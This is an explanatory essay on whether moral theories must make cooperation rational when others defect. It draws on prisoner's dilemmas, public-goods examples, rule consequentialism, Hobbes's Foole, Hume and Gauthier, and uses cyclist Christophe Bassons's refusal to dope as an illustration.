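# Must a moral theory make cooperation rational? Judging ethics when other people defect

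## The problem: good rules, and people who do not follow them

A moral theory is a systematic account of what people ought to do and why. Many moral theories contain rules that would benefit everybody if everybody followed them, such as not cheating or paying one's share. But some people break these rules, and those who follow them can end up worse off than the people around them, or can even do harm by acting as though everyone else were following them too. Philosophers disagree about how much this counts against a theory. Some of the disagreement is about morality and self-interest, and goes back at least to Plato. The rest is about what a decent person should do when others break the rules. Much of the vocabulary for both debates comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

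The French cyclist Christophe Bassons kept a rule that his colleagues were breaking. In the late 1990s he rode for Festina, a team with an organised doping programme, and according to Cyclingnews' *Bassons rejects Jalabert's EPO defence* he refused to take part in it. During the team's doping scandal at the 1998 Tour de France, his teammates named him as the only rider not using drugs. According to the cycling site road.cc, Bassons says he turned down a large pay rise that depended on his taking EPO, a drug that increases red blood cells. He rode the 1999 Tour for a different team and wrote a newspaper column during the race. According to Cyclingnews' *Bassons*, he wrote in the column that he was "shocked" by one of Lance Armstrong's stage wins, and Armstrong confronted him. In *Book extract*, a passage from his autobiography, Bassons blames French riders as much as Armstrong for driving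 him out of the race.

The two men met again in 2013. Armstrong told Bassons that he had started doping in 1994, when his managers grew impatient for results and talked of sending him back to Texas. Bassons had felt the same pressure and refused to dope. But he said in a Cyclingnews interview, *Christophe Bassons*, that his salary doubled because he became known as "Mister Clean", which his sponsor loved. Some of what he went through also came from talking about doping rather than from riding without it.

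Suppose, for simplicity, that the drugs help every rider about equally. If everyone dopes, the riders finish in much the same order as if nobody had, and they all carry the medical risk. They would therefore all prefer a clean race to a doped one. But each rider goes faster by doping whatever the others do, so each has a reason to dope.

### Two people

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. People *cooperate* when they do their part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, and *defect* when they don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide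 whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), is about two soldiers with mortars who hold a mountain pass. If both stay at their posts, they stop the enemy, though both will almost surely suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If one stays and the other flees, the one who stays dies and the other has just enough time to escape. Scoring each soldier's outcomes from best to worst as 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives this table, in which the first number in each cell belongs to the person choosing the row:

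| | Other cooperates (stays) | Other defects (flees) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (stay)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect (flee)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column soldier stays, the row soldier gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If the column soldier flees, the row soldier gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. Fleeing is better in both cases, so the row soldier need not guess what the other will do, or even know how the other ranks the outcomes. The column soldier can reason the same way, so they both flee.

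A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In this game, the only one is for both players to defect, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, either could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

The one stable outcome, mutual defection, is also a bad one for the players. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no available alternative gives somebody more without giving somebody else less. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation gives both players 2 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are, because any change from them that helps one player leaves the other worse off. David Gauthier (1983) pointed out in *The Incompleat Egoist*, a pair of lectures on whether egoism is rational, that every outcome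 in the game is either an equilibrium or Pareto-optimal, and none is both. Pareto-optimality here depends only on what the players get, so other people may still benefit from mutual defection, as when two guilty prisoners both confess.

The same four numbers can describe an ordinary trade, where nobody is in danger. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose, who owns a red cap but prefers blue. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, then keeping one's cap and receiving the other's is worth 3, swapping is worth 2, not trading is worth 1, and giving a cap away for nothing is worth 0. So an ordinary trade has the structure of the dilemma unless something ensures that both sides hand over the goods.

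The players don't have to be selfish either. The numbers represent whatever each player cares about, so two people devoted to different good causes can face the same dilemma as two thieves. The dilemma can disappear if the numbers change because the players rank the outcomes differently. For example, a soldier who would rather die at his post than abandon a comrade may no longer prefer to flee.

### Ten people and a fund

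Larger groups face the same problem. Gauthier adapts an example from the political theorist Russell Hardin in which ten people must each decide whether to put $5 into a common fund. Every $5 buys one unit of a good that all ten enjoy whether or not they paid, and each unit is worth $1 to each of them.

Let *n* be the number of *other* people who contribute. A member who also contributes gets the benefit of *n* + 1 units and pays $5, which leaves *n* − 4 dollars. A member who defects gets the benefit of *n* units and pays nothing, which leaves *n* dollars.

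| Others who contribute | Net gain if one contributes | Net gain if one defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $4 |
| 5 | $1 | $5 |
| 9 | $5 | $9 |

In every row, a member does $4 better by defecting, whatever the others do. A $5 contribution produces $10 of benefit, but only $1 of it goes back to the contributor, and the other nine members get the rest. If all ten defect for this reason, each ends up with $0. If all ten had contributed, they would have produced $100 of benefit for $50, and each would have gained $5.

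The cases between those two extremes matter most for judging a moral theory. A contributor does better than with no fund at all only if at least five others also contribute. If seven people contribute, each gains $2 and each of the three defectors gains $7. If three contribute, each loses $2 and each of the seven defectors gains $3. Defectors always do exactly $5 better than the contributors who make their gains possible.

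The fund also differs from the two-person game, where every outcome is either an equilibrium or Pareto-optimal. The fund's only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. But no outcome with five or fewer contributors is Pareto-optimal, since moving to full contribution would leave nobody with less and at least five people with more. An outcome with two or three contributors is therefore neither an equilibrium nor Pareto-optimal.

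Gauthier concedes that in real cases each further unit of a public good is usually worth less than the one before, so someone may find the first few units worth buying even if nobody else contributes. The supply still falls short of the best level, because past some point everyone would rather free-ride on what is already there. He sees the same structure in pollution, where the polluter keeps the savings and everyone breathes the smoke, and in taxation, where even a government that spent its money wisely would have to make people pay.

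The ten defectors did badly as a group, but this does not show that each of them chose badly. Gauthier warned against that inference, and the economist Mancur Olson had warned in the 1960s against the reverse one, that a group of rational people will act as one rational person would. A member who ends up with $0 can fairly reply that the other nine caused the loss, since contributing alone would have meant losing $4. Gauthier thought this defence of the egoist failed in the end, but his reason concerns a person's settled way of choosing, and it requires much more argument than pointing to the $0 result.

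### Complying with a rule and accepting it

Suppose a moral rule tells each of the ten people to contribute. *Full compliance* means that everyone does what the rule, or the moral theory behind it, requires. *Partial compliance* means that only some people do.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, point out that noncompliance can be more or less widespread, can involve more or less important requirements, and can have different causes. The causes need separate attention. A member of the fund who cannot spare $5 and one who would rather spend it on dinner leave the contributors with the same shortfall, but only the second is to blame. Kugelberg and Stemplowska generally reserve "noncompliance" for wrongful conduct. They also distinguish the question of what those who mean to comply should do, given that others will not, from the question of how to frame requirements for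 people who are all likely to slip sometimes.

Lawmakers routinely deal with people who do not follow the rules. May (2021) observes in *Why Strict Compliance?* that a good argument for a tax code or a speed limit should not presume that everyone will obey it. Political philosophers have often assumed that everyone will comply, and their dispute over "ideal" and "non-ideal" theory is partly about whether they should. Valentini (2012) finds in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* that the same labels also cover two other contrasts, one between utopian and realistic theories and one between describing a final goal and describing the way there.

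Accepting a rule means taking it to heart, while complying with it means acting as it says. A member of the fund who pays only because a collector is standing at the door complies without accepting. A member who believes in the rule, feels guilty, and spends the $5 anyway accepts it without complying. The difference matters to rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general adoption would have the best results. Early rule consequentialists judged rules by the results of compliance, but most later ones judge them by the results of acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that accepted rules have effects beyond the acts they produce, such as reassuring people and deterring wrongdoing. Teaching rules also takes effort, and it takes more when they are complicated or demanding.

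Which rules look best can depend on whether we assume full or partial compliance. If all ten members have internalized the rule, always pay, and know this about one another, then teaching a second rule about how to treat defaulters would take effort and bring little or no benefit. A code designed for that group would therefore leave it out, and the first time somebody failed to pay, the other nine would have no rule for how to respond.

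### Three demands on a moral theory

Someone who objects that a moral theory "does not work when other people defect" may be asking for any of three things. The first is that following the theory should benefit the person who follows it. Hobbes's Foole makes this demand when he holds that it is sometimes reasonable to break a promise after the other side has kept theirs. The second is that things should go well if everyone follows the theory. The third is that the theory should give sound guidance when some people do not follow it. Critics often confuse these demands, but a theory can meet one and fail another.

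The fund gives an example of each. "Always contribute" goes well if everyone follows it, since each person gets $5, but it does not pay, since any member could have had $4 more by defecting. "Do whatever gains you most, given what the others do" pays each person who follows it in any given round, but leaves all ten with $0 if they all follow it. "Contribute if at least five others do" protects its followers from losing money when too many people defect, but all ten can follow it and contribute nothing, because each is waiting for the others.

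That last rule is sound guidance only if the aim is to keep its followers from losing money, and not everyone accepts that aim. A lone contributor loses $4, but the other nine gain $9 between them. Anyone who counts every person's dollars equally will say that the lone contributor did the right thing, even though low turnout made it costly. On that view, partial compliance raises a question of fairness, about how much one person should bear because others will not do their share.

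In other cases, doing one's part alone helps nobody. Kugelberg and Stemplowska borrow an illustration from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient's best treatment is to take two pills, one that cures a pain and another that prevents the nausea the first one causes. The nausea is worse than the pain, so if the second pill runs out, taking the first alone is worse than taking neither. A moral rule can likewise be good only in combination with what other people were supposed to do. This possibility underlies the ideal-world objection, the complaint that a rule that is excellent if everyone follows it can be disastrous to follow when some do not.

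## Deciding whether a moral theory has to pay the person who follows it

Any member of the ten-person fund can get $4 more by breaking the rule "always contribute". Whether that counts against the rule depends on which of several things people mean when they say that morality has to pay.

The strongest version of the demand is that doing what morality requires must always serve the interests of the person who does it. "Always contribute" fails that test in every round. A weaker version is that acting morally must never be contrary to reason, which leaves open what gives people reasons. If only their own interests do, giving up $4 is contrary to reason and the two versions are equivalent. If other people's interests count too, a member could reasonably give up $4 so that the other nine gain $9 in total.

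Many recent philosophers state the demand in terms of *sufficient reason*. People have sufficient reason to do something when enough counts in favour of it to justify doing it rather than anything else they could do. This is a slightly stronger requirement than that the act not be contrary to reason. If a rule told members to salute the collecting box, saluting would do them no harm, so it would hardly be contrary to reason, but nothing would count in favour of it either.

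In *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, Portmore defends moral rationalism, the view that morality can require only what people have decisive reason to do. People have decisive reason to do something when the case for it is stronger than the case for any alternative. Suppose a member could reasonably either contribute or keep the money. That member has sufficient but not decisive reason to contribute, so if moral rationalism is true, contributing is not a duty.

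Moral rationalism does not imply that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. Archer discusses this point in *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness* and credits it to Portmore. What a person would lose by acting might instead limit what morality requires. If the member would go hungry without the $4, perhaps there is no duty to pay it, and then duty and interest do not conflict. So a theory can sometimes meet the demand by requiring less of people.

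### Reasons for making the demand

The best-known statement of the demand is in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon sets out a view of justice that he wants Socrates to refute. On this view, it is best to wrong others and get away with it, and worst to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot count on the best and fear the worst, so they agree to leave each other alone. In the two-person game, they settle for 2 because they would like 3 but fear 0. Glaucon adds the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king, and takes the throne. Glaucon doubts that anyone with such a ring would stay honest.

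Glaucon then makes the test as hard as he can by imagining an unjust man whom everyone thinks just, and a just man whom everyone thinks unjust and who is tortured to death for it. Socrates has to show that the just man is still better off, so he can't argue that cheats usually get caught. He replies that justice is something like health of the soul, which is good for its owner whatever other people think.

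Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, gave the demand its most quoted form when he wrote that, when we sit down "in a cool hour", we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we believe that it serves our happiness or is "at least not contrary to it". Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, takes this to suggest that a good answer to that question would have to show that being moral is in one's interest. But Butler's sentence contains two standards, and the second is much easier to meet. A kindness that neither helps nor harms the person who performs it meets the second but not the first. Butler also prefaced the thought with "Let it be allowed", and readers disagree about whether he believed it or was making a concession to his congregation.

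McClennen (2010) made a more recent case for the demand in *Rational Choice and Moral Theory*, arguing that grounding morality in rational self-interest is the only epistemologically respectable way to justify moral principles. This approach is attractive because nearly everyone cares how their own life goes, whereas an argument that starts from sympathy or duty will not move somebody who feels neither. Yet McClennen also thought that most attempts to derive morality from the theory of rational choice had failed, because the models yield much less than their builders hoped. He did not think ordinary self-interest was enough, so he proposed rethinking what it means to be rational and developing a theory of genuinely cooperative activity.

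### What morality adds to prudence

In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A moral theory that always told people to do what is best for themselves would therefore tell both soldiers to flee, and each would end up with 1 instead of 2. If it told either soldier to stay, he would do worse by obeying than by fleeing. So no theory can get both soldiers to cooperate and also make every choice it requires the best one for the person who follows it. Someone who insists that a moral theory must always benefit its followers has to give up on cooperation in such cases, or show that the numbers are wrong because something like conscience or punishment has changed them.

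Kurt Baier built this conflict into his definition of morality. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), he described morality as a set of rules "designed to overrule self-interest" wherever everyone would benefit if they all set their interests aside. In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), Gauthier pointed out that Baier had not shown how this was possible, and set out to show it. He thought everyone agrees that we would all be worse off if people always followed prudence instead of morality. If so, morality must benefit people in some way that prudence cannot.

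His example is a disarmament pact between two nations, whose payoffs have the same order as those in the two-person game. If each nation can see what the other does, a prudent nation keeps the pact, because cheating would lead the other to cheat and restart the arms race. But if a nation can hide its weapons, prudence favours hiding them, whatever the other does. Both nations would be better off if each also gave up the weapons it could hide, but merely prudent nations will not do so. They will try to make cheating visible, and will miss out on the benefit where they cannot.

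Truth-telling has the same structure when nobody could detect the lie. If everyone is truthful in such cases, each of us gains more from other people's honesty than we lose through our own. But our honesty doesn't cause theirs, so it doesn't bring us that gain. Gauthier draws what he calls a surprising conclusion, that a moral person does worse than a prudent one would even when everyone else is moral, not just when everyone else is merely prudent. In the fund, contributing is the worse choice for a member even when the other nine contribute.

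If "Why should we be moral?" asks why all of us should be moral rather than prudent, the answer is that each of us will do better. But if each person is asking "Why should *I* be moral?", that answer assumes that everyone else will do whatever I do. They won't, so advantage favours not being moral. Gauthier concluded that people who need a non-moral reason for being moral "cannot have it". He thought it would have been odder if they could, since advantage can hardly justify accepting a real disadvantage.

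Gauthier also thought that mutual advantage was not a sufficient basis for morality. Suppose one of the nations in the pact develops a missile defence that it could install in secret. It now gets 2 if both nations cheat and 1 if both keep the pact, while the other nation's payoffs stay the same. A nation that keeps its agreements only while they are advantageous will drop this one. A trustworthy nation will keep it, even though its expectations have turned out wrong. Gauthier thought it likely that nations or people who know each other to be trustworthy can make agreements that others cannot. But even they need not care about fairness, since a bargain they honour can benefit everyone while giving one side nearly all the gains.

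Gauthier later withdrew the claim that there is no non-moral reason to be moral. By 1983 he held that moral principles are principles of rational choice, which a rational person would act on when they expect others to do the same. He thought that simply pursuing the best available payoff works when a person's surroundings are fixed, as they are for a shopper facing set prices, but goes wrong when people choose in response to one another. In the theory he called constrained maximization, he changed the account of what it is to choose rationally, rather than claiming that undetected cheating has some hidden disadvantage for the cheater.

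### Asking for a reason to do one's duty

Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, rejected the demand that a moral theory benefit the person who follows it. He thought that people begin to do moral philosophy when they notice how much their duties require them to give up and want proof that these really are their duties. One kind of answer, which he found in Plato, Butler and Mill, is that doing our duty will make us happy. Prichard replied that this, even if true, would make us want to keep our promises but would not show that we ought to. Similarly, learning that a medicine will cure us removes our reluctance to take it but does not show that we are obliged to.

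Other philosophers say that we ought to do our duty because something good comes of it, or because the act itself is good. Prichard also rejected these answers. When we think we ought to pay a debt, he said, we are not thinking of the good the money will do the creditor. He thought an act's goodness depends on its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the act's goodness presupposes the duty and cannot explain it. If the motive is something like affection, the act may be good, but people do not feel obliged to act from a desire.

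Prichard himself thought that we grasp our obligations directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He allowed that people can ask for a reason when somebody has described the act incompletely. Someone can fairly ask "Why should I give her a present?" until they remember that she once did them a great kindness. After that, he thought, nothing remains to explain. He compared the demand for proof with doubting whether 7 × 4 is 28. We settle that doubt by doing the sum again, and he thought someone who doubts a duty should likewise return to the situation that gave rise to it, or imagine it vividly.

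Prichard's point about profit is a good one. Christophe Bassons earned money by being known as clean, but that is not why he ought to have refused the drugs, and he would have been just as right if his sponsor had dropped him. Prichard's claim that duties are self-evident is harder to accept, because people disagree about what their duties are. He replied that some people are less morally developed than others, or have not thought carefully enough about the situation, but each side of a disagreement can say that about the other.

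Besides, someone who asks "Why should I be moral?" may already accept that they have a duty. Hooker reads the question as asking whether I ought, all things considered, to do what I morally ought to do. A member of the fund can be certain that contributing is a duty and still wonder whether to do it, and Prichard's argument does not help that person. Defining morality as whatever people have most reason to do does not help either. The demand would then be met trivially, and the member would still not know whether to pay the $5.

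Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so they bind us whatever we want and whether or not we benefit from following them. He would therefore say that a moral act is never contrary to reason, though it may be very bad for the person who does it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant held that the act has no moral worth because its motive is gain. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) describes an egoist who likewise does nothing wrong when he pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward.

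If morality always paid, prudent people would do everything it requires. Morality would still give them another motive for doing those things, which matters once circumstances change. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it pays will stop being honest when he serves a customer who will never return and never find out.

David Hume considered that kind of customer too. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asked what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that the duties it recommends "are also the true interest of each individual". But in the same book he introduced a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but thinks the wisest person keeps the rule while taking advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be difficult to find an answer the knave would accept. He could say that knaves often overreach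 and get caught, and that honest people have a peace of mind they would not trade for money. These replies give little reason for honesty to someone who is careful and does not care about that peace of mind.

This may mean only that no argument will persuade the knave, not that he is right, since some people cannot be persuaded of plain facts either. He would have a stronger case if self-interest had an authority over him that morality lacked. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), doubted that it had. If the egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, others may ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Some philosophers hold that people have reason only to pursue what they want now. Hooker argues against this view, partly because he thinks moral requirements give people reasons whatever they currently want. But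 anyone who accepts the view cannot assume that a person's long-term interests are the standard morality has to meet.

Sidgwick thought it self-evidently reasonable to aim at one's own greatest happiness, and just as reasonable to aim at everyone's. He found that the law, public opinion and conscience bring the two aims together only some of the time. A God who rewarded duty would always bring them together, but he did not think ethics could establish that such a God exists. In the fund, a contribution costs the member $4 and leaves the group $5 better off, so the principle of aiming at everyone's happiness favours paying, and the principle of aiming at one's own favours keeping the money. Sidgwick found no further principle to decide between them, and regarded this as a failure at the foundations of ethics.

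Normative pluralists think Sidgwick had no single answer to find, because there is no truth about what a person ought to do overall, only truths about what they ought to do according to morality, prudence, or some other standpoint. Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl defends this view and appeals to Sidgwick in support of it. Hambly (2024) disputes that appeal in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*. Sidgwick's own reaction seems to count against the appeal, since he would hardly have been so troubled if he had never expected a single answer.

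Hooker himself argued that moral reasons sometimes outweigh self-interested ones, but reluctantly concluded that they do not always do so. If he is right, people sometimes morally ought to do something that, all things considered, they ought not to do. Kant would deny this, and so would a moral rationalist, who would say that people have no duty on such occasions.

### Sacrifices that do no good

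So far, the doubts about whether to be moral have come from self-interest. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, raises a form of this doubt that would trouble even a perfectly unselfish person. He criticizes rule consequentialism, which Derek Parfit defended as part of a larger theory in *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit thought that morality would be undermined if people often had decisive reason to act wrongly.

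Portmore first argues that the good results of a set of acts give people a reason to do their part only if they can see to it that the rest of the set happens. Suppose that five trapped miners will survive only if Faisal pushes one button and then another. Faisal dislikes the miners and will not push the second button. He still has a reason to push the first, because he could push both if he chose to, and people don't lose their reasons by being unwilling to act on them. The same holds for Abe if he has to push the first button and Beatrice the second, and she would push hers if he told her to. But if Abe can't reach her and she isn't going to push it, he has no reason to push the first button, which will do nothing by itself.

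Rule consequentialists, however, require people to do things because of what would happen if everyone did them. Portmore imagines a world in which climate disaster will follow unless nearly everyone makes large sacrifices, but nobody is making them or ever will. One person's sacrifice would make no difference to the climate and would harm that person's family. Yet the rules that would be best if everyone followed them must require the sacrifice, because the disaster would happen if everyone followed rules that did not.

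The fund example needs a small change to work in the same way, since as it stands even a lone contribution helps the other members. Suppose the fund pays out nothing unless at least eight people contribute. If all ten contribute, each still gains $5, so "contribute" is still an excellent rule for everyone to follow. But if nobody else contributes, a member who follows the rule loses $5 and helps no one.

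Portmore then looks for some other reason to make the sacrifice. Nobody has promised to make it, and refusing harms no one. If anything, fairness counts against making it, since nobody else is doing so. Someone could make it to express concern for the environment, but recycling would express that with less sacrifice and do some good. Refusing also doesn't make people complicit in the disaster if they stood ready to do their part and tried to get others to join in. Parfit thought that people have a further reason to do something if it is their duty. Portmore doubts this, and thinks such a reason would be too weak anyway. Act consequentialists, who hold that people must always do whatever has the best results, also ask for great sacrifices, but those sacrifices achieve something.

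So if rule consequentialism is true, morality sometimes requires what people lack sufficient reason to do. Portmore concludes that either the theory is false or morality matters less than Parfit supposed. He thinks it makes little difference whether rule consequentialists judge rules by what happens when people follow them or accept them, or whether they allow for less than full compliance or acceptance. In a second climate case, everyone is sacrificing far more than the problem requires, and no one knows it. Rule consequentialists who choose rules by how likely people really are to follow them will have to require each person to make excessive sacrifices too.

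Parfit replied that the best rules could be conditional. One of them might require people to follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them, unless some others have not done so, and then to do whatever would make things go best given how those others are acting. Everyone could follow this rule by making the climate sacrifices. But everyone would also be following it if nobody made them, because a lone sacrifice would do no good and the rule never requires pointless sacrifices.

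Whether this works depends on how one judges a rule that people can follow in two ways. In the altered fund, ten people who follow Parfit's rule may all pay and gain $5 each, or all keep their money and gain nothing, while ten people who follow "contribute" are certain to gain $5 each. If the best rule has to guarantee the good result, Portmore is right that a conditional rule does not qualify. If it only has to allow that result, Parfit is right. Parfit thought it was too loose a test to ask only what happens when everyone follows a rule. The rule "do your part unless someone else has failed to, and after that do as you like" would pass, since nobody fails when everyone follows it. He therefore wanted rule consequentialists to consider what happens when other numbers of people follow a rule.

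Parfit had a separate answer for cases in which people cannot know what others will do. A doctor ought to give the treatment that the evidence favours, even though misleading evidence will occasionally lead to a treatment that kills the patient. Similarly, people may have a duty to make a sacrifice that will probably help, even if it turns out not to. This seems right, and it covers fund members who have good reason to expect nine other contributions. It does not cover members who know that nobody else will pay, so for them Parfit has to rely on the conditional rules.

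Portmore suggests that the trouble comes from Parfit's belief that moral principles are about what *all* of us ought to do, whereas the reasons that a person acts on are about what *each* of us ought to do. Gauthier had found the same ambiguity in the "we" of "Why should we be moral?" Portmore acknowledges that rule consequentialists who never accepted the demand can tolerate the gap. The demand also creates problems for other theories. In the *Précis* of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore says that he gave up utilitarianism because it requires unreasonable sacrifices and he could not reconcile it with moral rationalism. A convinced utilitarian could instead conclude that morality does require those sacrifices and that moral rationalism is therefore false.

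Two recent papers take opposite sides on this. In *Act and Rule Consequentialism* (2025), Suikkanen tries to keep a place for ideal rules while ensuring that people always have decisive reason to do what is right. He holds that acting from a virtue is good from the person's own point of view, and he uses the ideal rules to identify the virtues. The right act is whichever brings about the most good from that point of view. Suppose a father has promised to take his two children to the park, but could create slightly more happiness by taking the neighbour's three instead. Suikkanen argues that the father should keep his promise because acting from trustworthiness adds enough value to outweigh the extra happiness.

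But a trait counts as a virtue only if it is also desirable in the world as it is, so a disposition to make pointless sacrifices would not qualify. Suikkanen thereby closes the gap between duty and reason, but he does so by giving up the claim that an act is right because the ideal rules allow it. He concedes that his view turns into ordinary act consequentialism if acting from a virtue has very little value, and into ordinary rule consequentialism if it has a great deal.

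Roca (2026), in *Moral Rationalism and the Paradox of Compensation*, argues that people can have a duty even when their reasons, taken together, favour not doing it. Suppose a courier misses a delivery in order to take an injured stranger to hospital, and the customer loses money. The courier did the right thing, yet it seems appropriate to compensate the customer. Roca's explanation is that the customer's claim on the courier persists even though something more important outweighed the duty. He thinks we can say this only if we deny that a person's reasons fully determine their obligations. This is a good argument against tying duty tightly to reasons in cases where one particular person has a claim against another. It helps a rule consequentialist less with Portmore's climate case, where the sacrifice would benefit nobody and it is hard to say who would have a claim to it.

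## When cooperation pays: conscience, reputation and punishment

Philosophers who deny that a moral theory must benefit its followers can still ask how often it does. Gregory Kavka, who wrote on Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy, used the term *reconciliation project* for attempts to show that self-interest requires, or at least allows, people to act morally. Vanderschraaf (2009) reports in *The Invisible Foole* that Kavka believed most philosophers of his time thought the project was doomed. Much of the work on it has tried to answer the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651).

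### The Foole's argument

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes argues that people must keep their covenants, agreements that leave at least one side with something still to do. The Foole replies that everyone has to look after himself, so it is reasonable for a person to keep or break a covenant depending on which benefits him. He does not mind if people call the breach unjust. He is thinking especially of injustices that bring so much power that nobody can retaliate, as when an heir kills his father for the crown.

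In answering the Foole, Hobbes considered only people whose partner has already performed, or whom some power could force to perform. He thought that if neither side has done its part and nobody can make them, their promises are not really covenants.

David Hume described a similar difficulty in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, so both would gain by helping each other. If their payoffs are the same as the two soldiers', the first farmer, once helped, gets 3 by staying at home tomorrow and only 2 by returning the favour. The neighbour foresees this and would rather get 1 by not helping than 0 by helping for nothing. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests. This can happen even if the first farmer would have returned the favour, because his neighbour need only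 suspect him of reasoning like the Foole.

The Foole argues for what Kavka called *offensive* violations, in which people break a rule while others are keeping it. The suspicious neighbour's violation is *defensive*, because he breaks the rule expecting others to do so and not wanting to be the victim. Kavka thought that all of Hobbes's laws of nature forbid offensive violations and permit defensive ones.

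Hobbes's main remedy for mistrust was a government that punishes people who break covenants, with a penalty greater than what they expect to gain. In the two-person game, betraying a cooperator gains 1, so a fine above 1 is enough if the government always catches the offender. If it catches one offender in four, the fine has to be above 4. But governments do not enforce every promise, and most cannot detect every breach. Where enforcement fails, one reply to the Foole is that he has left something out of the payoffs, and another is that he has treated one event in a long series as the only one. Both replies accept the ordinary idea that a rational person chooses whatever has the best expected payoff.

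### Goods that come only with virtue

Plato argued in the *Gorgias* and the *Republic* that people who act unjustly corrupt their own souls, and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune anyone can suffer. Thomas Aquinas taught that theft is a mortal sin, so thieves risk being shut out of heaven. Hobbes also told the Foole that keeping covenants is the only way to heaven. But the Foole does not believe in God, and Vanderschraaf suspects the Foole would find talk of corrupt souls meaningless.

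In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick divided the rewards and penalties of duty into external and internal ones. The external ones are legal penalties and other people's approval, help or hostility. The internal ones include the pleasure of acting well and freedom from remorse. Leaving aside any hope of an afterlife, Sidgwick concluded that where duty and self-interest coincide, it must in many cases be "solely or chiefly" because of the internal ones.

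The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on game theory and ethics shows what guilt can do to a prisoner's dilemma. Let γ (gamma) be the cost of the guilt that people feel when they betray someone who has cooperated. They feel none when they defect against a defector, since that violation is defensive. If both players have this conscience, the two-person game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
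|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − γ |
| **Defect** | 3 − γ, 0 | 1, 1 |

If γ is above 1, betraying a cooperator is worth less than 2, so the best reply to a cooperative partner is to cooperate. Suppose Claudia has to do her part before Laura does. If Claudia knows that guilt over a betrayal would lower Laura's payoff by more than 1, she can expect Laura to reciprocate, so cooperating is Claudia's best choice even if she feels no guilt herself.

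When both people choose at the same time, guilt solves less of the problem. Cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, but defecting is still the best reply to defection, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* gets 2*p* on average by cooperating and (3 − γ)*p* + (1 − *p*) by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is 1/γ or more. With γ at 1.5, the player has to think the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. This kind of conscience makes people conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if they think others are likely enough to do the same.

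One objection is that some people feel little guilt. Hume's sensible knave does not care about the peace of mind that honest people enjoy, and the Foole seems to care only about things like money and other people's labour. The temptation may also be too great for people with a conscience, as in the Foole's favourite example, where the prize is a kingdom. If the payoff from betrayal were 10 instead of 3, guilt would have to reduce it by more than 8 to prevent betrayal.

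Laura gains from having a conscience, because without it Claudia would not perform and both would get 1 instead of 2. But Laura benefits because Claudia *believes* she has a conscience. If Laura could fake one, she would get 3.

### Virtue as the best bet

Some philosophers think that virtue benefits people over a whole life, even if single acts of virtue do not. Virtue ethicists, who make good character the central idea in ethics, often say that the virtues are the traits people need to flourish, or live well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), Plato and the Stoics held that virtue is sufficient for flourishing, while Aristotle thought people also need external goods that depend on luck. Most virtue ethicists regard virtuous activity as *part* of flourishing, so they would not agree that a successful cheat is living well. This argument is unlikely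 to persuade the Foole, who has a different idea of living well. The article accepts that there may be no external standard to settle such a disagreement between people with different views of human life.

Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, makes a claim that is easier for a sceptic to test. She says the virtues do not guarantee that a person will flourish, but they are "the only reliable bet". Arpaly's *It Ain't Necessarily So* quotes her comparison with a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking, exercise and drink less. The advice is right even though the patient may follow it and still get lung cancer, and some smokers live past a hundred. Christophe Bassons turned down a large pay rise by refusing to dope, and the peloton became hostile to him when he spoke out about doping, but one rider's fortunes don't show which way of life is the better bet.

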